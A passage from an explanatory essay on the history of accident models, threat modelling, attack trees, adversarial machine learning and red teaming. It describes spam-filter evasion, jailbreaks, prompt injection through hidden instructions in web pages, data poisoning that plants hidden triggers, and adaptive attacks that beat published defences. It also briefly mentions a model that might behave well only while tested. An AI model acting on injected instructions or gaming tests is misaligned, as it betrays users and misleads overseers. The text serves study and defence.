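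The popular picture of this idea is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason put forward in the 1990s. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes made on the day of the accident, while others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as a manager's decision years earlier to cut maintenance.

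At Tyler the slices were the software checks, the dose display, the intercom and the video monitor. The broken intercom and the unplugged monitor fit the picture of separate holes well. The dose display does not, because the overdose that the software checks let through overwhelmed the meter. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, fault the model for treating failure as random. This is a fair criticism of anyone who multiplies the chances of the holes as if they were independent, but it is less fair to Reason, because in his model one latent condition can open holes in several slices.

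Willis Ware also compared the operating systems of the 1960s to Swiss cheese, because they were full of security holes. The shared phrase is a coincidence. An intruder needed only one hole to get into one of these systems, whereas an accident in Reason's model requires a hole in every slice.

In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that older accident models suit losses caused by broken devices in fairly simple systems. Her own model, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), represents safety as a set of control loops rather than a row of barriers. In each loop, a controller, which may be a program, a person or a regulator, gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what it controls. An accident happens when the controls do not keep the system within its safety limits.

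For the Therac-25, one such limit is that the beam must never reach X-ray strength unless the target and filter are in place. An analyst takes each command, such as "beam on", and asks what would happen if the controller omitted it, gave it in the wrong state, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. The question about the wrong state leads the analyst directly to the hazard, without guessing which line of code might cause it. The analyst then repeats the exercise for the organisations above the machine. AECL controlled the design but had no procedure for following up reports of injuries. The FDA controlled AECL but got its information mainly from manufacturers. A later government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

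STAMP does not produce a probability, because Leveson thinks nobody can know the probabilities that matter. A regulator therefore cannot use it to check whether a plant meets a numerical limit, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals. It also depends on the analyst's diagram of the system, and will omit any controller the analyst leaves out of the diagram.

### "Accident" in machine learning

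In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped make accidents a research subject in machine learning. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning, or cover its cameras because they rewarded it for seeing no mess. It might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning, or bring habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous. They also asked how people could supervise the robot when they could check only a little of its work.

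As at the English chemical plant, the accidents in these examples can happen without any part failing. The robot does what its training rewards, and the reward is wrong. But *Concrete Problems* looks for remedies mainly in the robot's training, and leaves aside who would maintain the robot or who would hear about the first broken vase. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, count Perrow's kind of safety research among the roots of work on AI safety and ethics, but they trace the early focus of AI safety to worries about machines more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems* therefore borrows the word "accident" more than it continues the work of system safety.

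Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter he wrote in her honour. He argued that no choice about a model or algorithm can by itself make an AI system safe, and that analysts have to trace hazards through the whole system, including its users, the people it affects and the institutions in charge. Bo and colleagues cite his work as part of a widening of AI safety in response to critics who found the field too focused on technology.

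Kroll and colleagues continue this argument, saying that a system can be unsafe however well its model scores. The "AUC" in their title, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. They list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. To illustrate the last, they imagine a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug and a hospital that blames the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake. The Therac-25's operators were in a similar position, since they had to judge a machine that gave them false readings.

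Investigators could check the chemical plant's computer against its instructions, but a trained model has no written specification, which makes it harder to say what a failure is. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. But less money goes to Black patients than to white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A model could predict spending perfectly and still do this harm, so testing the accuracy of its predictions would not reveal the problem.

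Leveson's method avoids part of this difficulty, because its limits apply to the whole system and an analyst can write them without a specification for the model. A hospital could require that no patient receive a drug that clashes with one she already takes, and have the pharmacy's computer check every order against a list of known clashes. Like the circuits on the Therac-20, the check would work however the model behaved. Such a check requires a precise definition of the harm. No list covers "misleading advice", so a developer would probably filter it with another trained model, which has no written specification either.

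Kroll and colleagues cite site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large websites running, as a precedent. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. If they promise that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, they delay new features. Executives can overrule the delay, but they have to account for their decision afterwards. The example shows that software companies can hold themselves to limits when they want to. But a company loses money when its own site is down, and it has less reason to limit itself when the harm falls on others.

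The paper is less persuasive where it rejects questions about hypothetical future AI as a distraction from present harms. System safety began with people who tried to foresee accidents that had never happened, because even one would have been unacceptable. The Air Force's engineers had actual missiles to examine, however, so the paper's objection has some force against speculation about machines that nobody has designed, but less against studying what the next version of an existing model might do.

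Strong evidence shows that a developer cannot establish safety by testing the model alone. The spending model and the two Therac machines show this directly, since the same component can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. The evidence for particular remedies is much weaker. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters in which their six causes were present, so their cases cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid disaster. They report that little research has examined whether documenting models and data makes systems safer, and leave open whether STAMP will work as well for AI as it has elsewhere. A developer that adopted STAMP and then had no accidents could not be sure that STAMP was the reason.

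## The intelligent adversary and the threat model

An opponent differs from a random fault because he learns about the defence and changes his plan in response. A burglar who finds a new lock on the door tries the window. The software faults in the Therac-25 could not adapt in this way to the corrections AECL's engineers made.

Suppose a museum has two rooms and one guard, who can prevent any loss in the room where he stands. The gallery has £3 million to lose and the shop £1 million. If the danger is a burst pipe, equally likely in either room, the guard should always stand in the gallery. Half the bursts will then ruin the shop, so the average loss is £0.5 million per burst. But a thief who has watched the building will go to the shop every time and take £1 million. Against him, the guard does better to pick a room at random each night, with a three in four chance of choosing the gallery.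 The thief can then expect a quarter of £3 million from the gallery or three quarters of £1 million from the shop, which is £0.75 million in both cases. Against burst pipes, this random plan would be a mistake, because it would raise the average loss to £0.75 million. Game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann helped to found in the 1920s, deals with choices like the guard's and the thief's, where each side's best move depends on the other's.

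### The calculating enemy

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wrote that a physicist "has all the time in the world" for his experiments, because nature will not discover his methods and change its policy. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* reproduces a 1950 passage in which Wiener asked which of two devils the scientist is fighting, the Augustinian devil, which is mere disorder, or the Manichaean devil, an opponent who will bluff and cheat to win.

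Wiener had worked on a problem with a live opponent. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview (Najafi and Galison, 2003), describes how Wiener spent the next few years on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to calculate where a bomber would be a few moments later so that gunners could aim there. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated the pilot as a servomechanism, a device that measures its own error and corrects it. The predictor never went into service.

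*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) puts this work at the centre of a larger thesis. Wartime propaganda often drew the enemy as subhuman, and bomber crews saw only a distant target. Galison, a historian of science, found a third enemy in the laboratories, one who was cold, rational and hard to tell from a machine. In his account, three sciences formed around this figure. In cybernetics the enemy was a pilot, and in game theory he was a player who always finds the best reply. In operations research, in which scientists advised the armed forces on tactics, he was a submarine captain who changed his habits when he learned how aircraft were finding him. Galison argued that Wiener then extended the model from the enemy pilot to the Allied gunner and finally to human beings in general, and that the meaning of cybernetics cannot be separated from this origin.

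That last claim is the most open to objection. The historian David Mindell has documented feedback devices for guns, ships and telephone lines that engineers built before Wiener's project. Cybernetics also developed outside the American war effort. Hui (2023) collects essays on its history in several countries, including one on Britain by Andrew Pickering, who has argued elsewhere that the British version drew heavily on psychiatry and brain research. Wiener opposed nuclear weapons after the war and refused to do military research, according to a book chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list. The chapter's author still agrees with Galison that Wiener had used cybernetics to make better killing machines.

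The thesis also fits game theory better than it fits the predictor. Wiener's predictor could work only if a pilot's swerves followed a statistical pattern. A pilot who knew how it worked could have broken the pattern on purpose. That pilot would have been a Manichaean opponent, and the predictor was designed for an Augustinian one.

People working on computer security had their own reasons for imagining an enemy. When Bernard Peters told programmers in 1967 to treat programs as hostile, he worked for an intelligence agency. Galison's thesis reached the field much later, as Roque (2017) documents in *Validating Computer Security Methods*. Galison presented it to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, for a 2010 report on the science of cybersecurity, and again in a 2012 keynote to security researchers. JASON settled on a narrower phrase, "science in the presence of adversaries",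 which seems to come from cryptography.

Cryptographers give the clearest example of a threat model when they state what an attacker can do before claiming that a cipher is secure. The attacker might see only encrypted messages, or also have some of the originals, or run the encryption machine himself. A proof of security that assumes one attacker does not cover a stronger one.

Roque, who worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed that researchers decide whether they need to consider an intelligent adversary by asking if somebody could deliberately make their method fail. A botanist in a wildlife park can escape a flood by staying near high ground, because the water does not respond to her precautions. If she relies on staying near her truck, a tiger may learn to creep between her and the vehicle. She has to plan for how the tiger will react to her precautions, even though it has no interest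 in her research.

### From fault trees to attack trees

An attack tree has the same form as a fault tree, with an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) credits the first one to J. D. Weiss. His 1991 paper, in NIST's *Proceedings of the 14th National Computer Security Conference*, includes a "threat logic tree" for an intruder trying to gain an administrator's powers on a Unix computer. American defence contractors also drew threat logic trees. PPI's *Security Vulnerability Analysis* requires them to submit threat models in this form, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether Weiss or the military used the trees first.

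Amoroso (1994), in *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology*, described similar diagrams, which he called threat trees. According to Amenaza Technologies' *Attack Tree Origins*, he recalled first learning the method on a project with colleagues from the defence and intelligence communities. This suggests that he did not get it through his employer, AT&T Bell Laboratories, although engineers there had devised fault trees 32 years before his book. Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software, adds that much of the early research was secret.

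The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the method popular. He and three co-authors, two of them NSA employees, wrote a 1998 paper as part of a working group that the NSA sponsored. Kordy and colleagues give that paper as the first to use the name "attack trees", but Schneier had filed a patent application on attack trees in December 1996. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article, then brought them to ordinary programmers. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes his method as exactly the same as Weiss's, which had gone largely unnoticed before Schneier's work.

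The records of this descent are incomplete. Kordy and colleagues write that reliability engineering inspired Weiss and Amoroso, but they trace the method to fault trees because of the "obvious similarity" between the diagrams. A presentation from NDIA, an American defence industry association, describes fault trees as "adjusted" for attackers who cause faults on purpose. Schneier's article names no predecessors. In the patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), he reviews earlier methods but does not discuss fault trees or threat trees. He does discuss FIPS 65, the federal guideline on annual losses, and rejects it as inflexible because some things have no price. Without evidence that Schneier knew Weiss's work, we cannot show that his own derived from it. Threat trees very likely derived from fault trees, but the evidence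 comes from later accounts.

### What an attack costs

Take the launcher from the fault-tree example, where the unwanted event happens if A occurs, or if B and C occur together. Now suppose these are steps that an attacker can pay for, at costs of 100, 20 and 30. Schneier's rules are:

- **AND:** add the costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step.
- **OR:** take the lowest cost, because he will choose the cheapest way in.

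B and C together cost 20 + 30 = 50, which is less than the 100 for A, so the attacker pays 50. If the defender doubles the cost of A to 200, the attacker still pays 50, and the defender's spending has no effect. Halving the probability of A in the fault tree did cut the total risk, by about a quarter, because accidental failures don't shift to the weaker part when A is strengthened. The defender gains more by working on C. With A at 100, raising the cost of C from 30 to 60 raises the cost of the attack to 80. But if C goes up to 200, the attacker switches to A and pays 100, so any spending that takes C above 80 is wasted.

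The failure probabilities do not apply to an attacker either. The engineers multiplied 0.02 by 0.05 because a false command and a broken safety switch would coincide only by chance. An attacker who needs both can disable the switch first and send the false command when he is ready.

Safety and security analyses can use the same diagram but not the same arithmetic, so Schneier goes too far in his patent when he says the analysis can be exactly the same. He calls safety a matter of security "with entropy as the attacker", meaning that random disorder takes the attacker's place. His rule adds the probabilities of independent alternatives. In his example of a safe, a thief has a 70 per cent chance of picking the lock and an 80 per cent chance of cutting the safe open, which would add up to 150 per cent. If the two attempts are independent, a thief who tries both succeeds 94 per cent of the time.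 A thief with time for only one attempt chooses to cut the safe open and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

The magazine article shows how an attacker switches methods when one becomes too expensive. The cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe an employee for $20,000. If the owner pays the employee enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him. Schneier made the same argument about PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Users argued over whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker could record what they typed more easily than break either key. He compared a longer key to one enormous stake in the ground, which helps only if the enemy runs straight into it.

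An analyst using a tree of costs also needs to describe the attacker. Graduate students are unlikely to bribe anyone, while organised criminals may risk prison. The analyst can also miss a branch, just as Boeing's engineers could miss a shared cause. Schneier suggested adding a branch for "unknown attack" and giving it a low cost if the analyst had not spent long looking. This makes the possible gap explicit, but the figure reflects the analyst's effort more than the system's strength.

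Engineers still use probabilities in security. *Model-Based Evaluation* (Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi) found that quantitative models were much less common in security than in the study of reliability. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) argues for using probabilities for weapon systems, because a programme that faces no effective cyberattack should spend its money on something else. PPI's requirement specifies conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if attempted. Testers can estimate that chance, at least for attacks they know about, without guessing whether anyone will try.

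Other methods put less weight on the attacker's character. Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* dates STRIDE, which Microsoft adopted, to a 1999 paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user or tampering with data, which programmers apply to each part of a design. The resulting threat model is mainly a list of what could go wrong. Anthropic's definition, the ways that models might pose threats, is closer to this usage than to the cryptographer's description of an attacker. However, the similarity alone does not show that Anthropic took it from Microsoft.

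### Attacks on machine learning

Spam filters brought adaptive opponents into machine learning. A simple filter learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a limit. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 3, "claim" has a weight of 2, and the limit is 4. "Claim your prize" totals 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda" and "invoice", which have a weight of −1 each because they mostly appear in office mail, the total falls to 3 and the message gets through with the advertisement still readable.

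*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on this weakness to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could defeat spam filters. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where word filters could not read it. Once filters could extract the text, spammers obscured it with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spammers' programs.

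In 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified such attacks in general terms. An attacker may be able to corrupt the examples a model learns from, which researchers call poisoning, or only the inputs it receives afterwards, which they call evasion. He may want a harmful message to get past the filter, or he may want the filter to make so many mistakes that people turn it off. He may target one particular victim or any. Later versions, including Biggio and Roli's, added what the attacker knows. He may have a full copy of the model, or he may only be able to send it inputs and see the answers. Even then he knows something about the training data, since anyone attacking a program that identifies animals can assume it learned from pictures of animals.

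A test in 2013 showed why the attacker's knowledge matters. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked one version as aggressively as they could. Only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files got past it, and the two suspected that its complicated, nonlinear mathematics protected it. Biggio's group realised that the attack suited simple, linear filters like the one for spam, and designed another for nonlinear ones. Their program repeatedly calculated which small change to a file would lower its suspicion score fastest, and made that change. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable after all, which meant that so few files had got past theirs in 2013 because their first attack was weak.

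Christian Szegedy and colleagues found a similar effect in pictures at about the same time, while studying what a neural network had learned about objects. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer, and expected to have to change the background or the object's shape. Instead, the changes were almost invisible to people. The result circulated in 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. It drew so much attention that many later papers treat 2014 as the start of adversarial machine learning.

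Biggio and Roli call the 2014 date a misconception. They had a stake in correcting it, because the usual story leaves out their own group's work, but the record supports them. Researchers held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial settings at one of the field's main conferences in 2007. Whether 2004 is the beginning depends on the definition, since Biggio and Roli mention still earlier work in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers. Wide interest in attacks on deep networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI, began in 2014, and researchers who joined at that point rediscovered several older results.

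Biggio and Roli also object to the emphasis on tiny changes. Szegedy's group needed small changes to study how sensitive a network is, but an attacker who can alter a picture more without being caught will do so to make the wrong answer more certain. Biggio and Roli propose plotting a model's accuracy against the amount of change the attacker may make. One model may be better than another on untouched pictures but much worse once the changes grow, and a single test with minimal changes could hide this.

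In 2018 Justin Gilmer of Google and colleagues questioned whether attackers would need to make invisible changes to images. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An invisible change is useful only if a person is checking the images and the attacker must use a particular image but can alter almost every pixel in it. Few real attackers are in that position. Limiting attacks to invisible changes did give researchers a problem they could state exactly and compare results on, but a defence against such changes may offer little protection against an attacker free to make visible ones.

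### Attacks on language models

An attacker can write input to a language model in plain words. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and an AI agent that reads the text for its user follows them. The user may have done nothing wrong, and the attacker doesn't need direct access to the user's computer.

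Defences against both have followed the same course as the PDF detector. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Poisoning has also proved easier than many researchers expected. In the same month, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 tampered documents could plant a hidden trigger in each model they tested, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could plant more dangerous behaviour with so few documents.

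In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it. This figure depends on the attacker in the same way. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent ten versions of a request would get at least one through about 59 per cent of the time. A real attacker may do better, because he can learn from each refusal, or worse, because the company may notice the attempts and close his account.

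In all these attacks the opponent is a person outside the model. Some AI safety researchers now treat the model itself as a possible adversary, one that might recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends.

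## Red teams and penetration tests

A red team is a group of people who play the opponent described in a threat model and look for weaknesses in a plan, a building or a computer. AI red teaming draws on two practices that the records show developed separately. Officers played the enemy in war games, and specialists known as tiger teams broke into computers to test their security. AI red teaming takes its name from the war games and most of its method from the tiger teams, though popular histories trace a single line from Prussian war games through the Cold War to chatbots.

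### Red and blue in war games

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the term traces back to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, adds that most Prussian soldiers wore blue.

*Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a handbook for students at the US Naval War College, gives a different sequence. In 1812 a Prussian named von Reisswitz showed the king a game with porcelain blocks on a plaster landscape. His son, an artillery lieutenant, moved the game onto maps in 1824. McHugh mentions red and blue pieces only in the son's version, and does not connect either colour with the enemy. *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?*, an article on the history of war games, also dates the arrival of the first rules in Prussian regiments to the summer of 1824.

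In the son's game, a director gave each side a written account of its situation, and the players replied with written orders. Each move represented two minutes of fighting. The map showed only troops that the other side could have seen, and dice helped determine the losses. Both sides played to practise command, whereas a modern red team would look for flaws in a plan that the army meant to carry out.

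American planners later used colours for countries. Before the Second World War, Orange meant Japan, Black meant Germany and Red meant Great Britain. *Blue versus Purple* (Friedman, 2017) documents that the Naval War College called the Soviet side Purple when it began playing war games against the Soviet Union in 1946.

By 1964 "Red Team" could mean the enemy in general. That September, senior American officials played a game about Vietnam in which the Red Team represented the whole communist side. Within that team, China was at times Yellow, North Vietnam Brown and the Soviet Union Green. The Red players avoided fighting the Americans directly and worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government. The game suggested that gradually increasing the bombing would strengthen North Vietnam's will to resist, but the United States began such a campaign the following year.

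*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites later histories for the claim that the armed forces formally used "red team" in the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour. At RAND, red clearly meant the Soviet Union by the early 1980s, when staff there were building a computerised war game with Red and Blue programs for the two superpowers. *Being "Red"* (Rosenberg, 1988) uses the colour in the same way for games at the Naval War College. The Soviet explanation of the term therefore fits the later Cold War well. The Prussian game may have started the habit of colouring the two sides red and blue, but nobody has documented a link between its pieces and the American term.

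*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) repeats a story that traces the red team still further back, to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood, though this connection is a later analogy.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA created a "Red Cell", and the US Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the military's record with red teams "mixed at best".

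### Tiger teams

RAND also played a part in the early history of penetration testing, which may be one reason people conflate it with red teaming. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, RAND had already carried out penetration studies for the government by the time Ware and Peters spoke in Atlantic City in 1967. In these studies, its researchers tried to get around the controls of early time-sharing systems.

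Slayton (2021), in *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, writes that the tiger teams of the late 1960s and early 1970s were based in American intelligence organisations. They tried to take control of several of the most advanced computers of the day, and they always succeeded. The work also taught them how to attack. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, argues that the Department of Defense drove the development of these methods and that American agencies eventually used them against other countries. When an interviewer asked Roger Schell in 2012 whether the tests had led to offensive work, he replied that "[we] didn't consider ourselves stupider than the adversary". Records of any early offensive operations remain secret.

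A tiger team's report gave a system's owner a list of security flaws to fix. Schell, the Air Force officer behind the Anderson Report, called this routine "penetrate and patch" and thought it hopeless. He had seen organisations spend millions of dollars on securing their systems, and then the next team still got in. Even a failed attack would not have reassured him, because the testers might have lacked skill or imagination.

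Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 systems have a serious hole. A weak team finds the hole in 15 of them and passes the other 85 systems, of which 35, or 41 per cent, have a hole. A strong team finds 48 of the holes and passes 52 systems, of which two, or 4 per cent, have one. The owner of a system that passes gets the same clean report from either team, and cannot interpret it without knowing how good the team was. If every system has a hole, as the experience of the 1970s suggested, every clean report is wrong. Schell wanted to replace this kind of testing with mathematical proof.

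### From break-ins to chatbots

Companies kept using penetrate and patch because a list of security flaws was useful and proof that a system was secure was rarely available. According to Majumdar and colleagues, National Security Agency red teams tested classified systems in the 1980s, and "tiger team" was still a common name for such groups in the 1990s. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009) reports that companies were hiring tiger teams to test their networks. It credits the Air Force with pioneering the practice, which is too simple given RAND's earlier studies.

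StrategyPage also describes how the two histories met in the Air Force. Pilots had grown used to practising against other Americans who flew with American tactics, so the service formed "aggressor" units to imitate foreign forces. It later created similar units for space and for computer networks. Officers in the network units played a foreign enemy, as in a war game, by breaking into computers.

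Security specialists now often distinguish red-team exercises from penetration tests. In a penetration test, experts look for holes in particular computers, and the people who run them usually know about it. In a red-team exercise at a bank, the testers might first agree with a few executives on a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and on what is off limits. They study the staff and the building, and may try a deceptive e-mail or an unlocked door. The bank's defenders, the blue team, get no warning. The testers can then report on both the machines and how people behaved, such as whether anyone noticed an alarm and whom they told. The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team Long Live Red Teaming* quotes a standard definition along these lines, in which a red team imitates an adversary's attack on an enterprise.

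*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, recommended that AI developers use red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's systems and practices. The report described this as a common tool in cybersecurity and the military, so there is documentary evidence that the idea came to AI from those fields.

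The method changed in 2022, when developers applied it to language models. Two projects that year targeted only a model's conversation, not an organisation. In one, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to write questions for another and a classifier, a program trained to sort text, to pick out the offensive replies. In the other, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and published 38,961 of their attacks.

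In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI made this broader usage official. It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and counted discriminatory answers and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. Companies building models that might seriously threaten national security had to give the government the results of their red-team tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the broad meaning remained in use.

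Today a typical AI red teamer sends a model requests, by hand or with a program, and records the answers that its developer would not want. These might be insults, instructions for making a weapon or another person's private data. Some teams also attack the software around the model, but many exercises involve no building to enter, no employees to deceive and no blue team that might notice. Documents show where AI developers found the term "red team", but they often use it for something quite different from a staged attack on an organisation.

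### What the critics found

Almost everyone in the field approves of red teaming. In one survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that the leading AI laboratories should hire outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Feffer's group wanted to know what such teams actually do, and compared six exercises on systems from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Some developers tested once, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Most set a vague goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The choice of testers affected what the exercises could find:

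| Testers | Usual conditions | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked experts | Few limits on time; sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | The choice of experts influences which risks get attention |
| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | Limited time; can only send requests and read answers | They favour attacks that work quickly, and may leave harder ones untried |
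| Other language models | Usually full access to the tested model's parameters | The classifier catches only the kinds of offensive reply it has learned |

Developers in only three of the six cases published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming, as it is publicly defined, as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a term for measures that reassure people more than they protect them. They acknowledge that companies may do better work in private. They found their cases by searching news and public reports, so the six cannot show what is normal inside the industry.

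The executive order's reporting rule might have made one of these problems worse, because a company that had to send its results to the government would have had a reason to look less hard for weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning by Wood and Duggan that a red team "is not an audit", because people who feel audited share less about their weaknesses.

Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, ask who does the testing and whose idea of harm the testers apply. Their essay draws on the history of content moderation, the work of removing abusive posts from social media, and presents no new data. Platforms at first relied on their own engineers, who often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced. Later they passed much of the work to contractors, and the public was slow to notice the contractors' distress. AI developers now test their models with a similar mix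 of employees, outside experts, crowdworkers and volunteers. More than 2,000 people tried to make language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in August 2023. Employees may be unable to refuse such work or to speak publicly about what they find. Crowdworkers may spend the day getting models to describe violence or child abuse.

These working conditions are also relevant to Schell's argument. What a team can imagine depends on who is in it, and English-speaking engineers may report no problem with an answer that a speaker of another language would recognise as a threat. Tired or distressed testers are likely to find fewer problems.

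Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming was originally meant for thinking critically about a whole undertaking, and that AI red teams have abandoned this purpose. They want red teams to work through seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and to begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Their history supports this only if red teaming began in war games and strategy, because the tiger teams looked for technical flaws in finished systems from the start, much as AI red teams do. The practical case for the proposal is stronger, because a team that only sends requests to a model will not discover, for example, that a hospital has bought it for a job it cannot do.

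### A branch of computer security?

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues propose reuniting AI red teaming with the security profession. Three of them, including Feffer, had also worked on the 2024 study. The proposal draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of a normal security exercise, such as agreeing the rules with the system's owner or scanning for weak points.

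An attacker looking for the easiest way in would ignore this division of labour. If a company's AI assistant resisted every trick, the attacker would use a weak database password instead. Sinha and colleagues therefore want mixed teams to test the whole system by imitating a particular kind of attacker. They also want to adopt the security profession's rules of engagement and its procedures for telling a manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public.

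Opponents of the merger argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and needs its own reporting centres and rewards for finding flaws. They also fear that security habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teams adapted to the internet and to cloud computing. This reply addresses the speed of change better than the difference in subject matter. Knowing how to break into a network does not qualify someone to judge whether a chatbot has given a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, and Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in psychologists for such questions.

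They also concede that flaws in models are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often patch ordinary software by changing a few lines, but many flaws in models have no known fix even after testers find them. Researchers have made little progress in more than ten years of work on altered images that fool classifiers. Sinha and colleagues recommend putting controls around the model so that the system stays safe even when the model fails. The designers of the security kernel had a similar aim when they tried to make the rest of the operating system harmless.

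### Schell's argument today

A developer who reports that a red team found no serious problem is in the same position as the owner with the clean report. Readers need to know how skilled the testers were, how long they had and what access they got, but Feffer and colleagues found that developers often leave this out. Schell's warning has also come true for language-model defences. Most of those tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* had withstood their designers' own attacks but failed against stronger ones.

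The best reply is that a successful test proves a flaw exists. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a poison, this shows that the model doesn't always refuse, and the developer can hold the model back or add a filter. Schell himself relied on successful tests when he cited tiger teams' break-ins as evidence that existing systems were insecure. His argument is a reason not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to stop testing.

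Testers can also estimate how many flaws they have missed, using a calculation ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five that the first also found. The second team has therefore found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain.

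The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams start with the same well-known tricks, they might find ten of the same flaws, and the estimated total would be 30, of which they have already found 25. The model would look much safer because both teams started with the same tricks. Feffer's crowdworkers, who kept returning to attacks that worked quickly, would produce this kind of error.

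A developer can measure a team's skill more directly by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds. But somebody had to think of the planted flaws, so a good score is little evidence that the team would find attacks nobody has imagined yet.

### Cyber ranges

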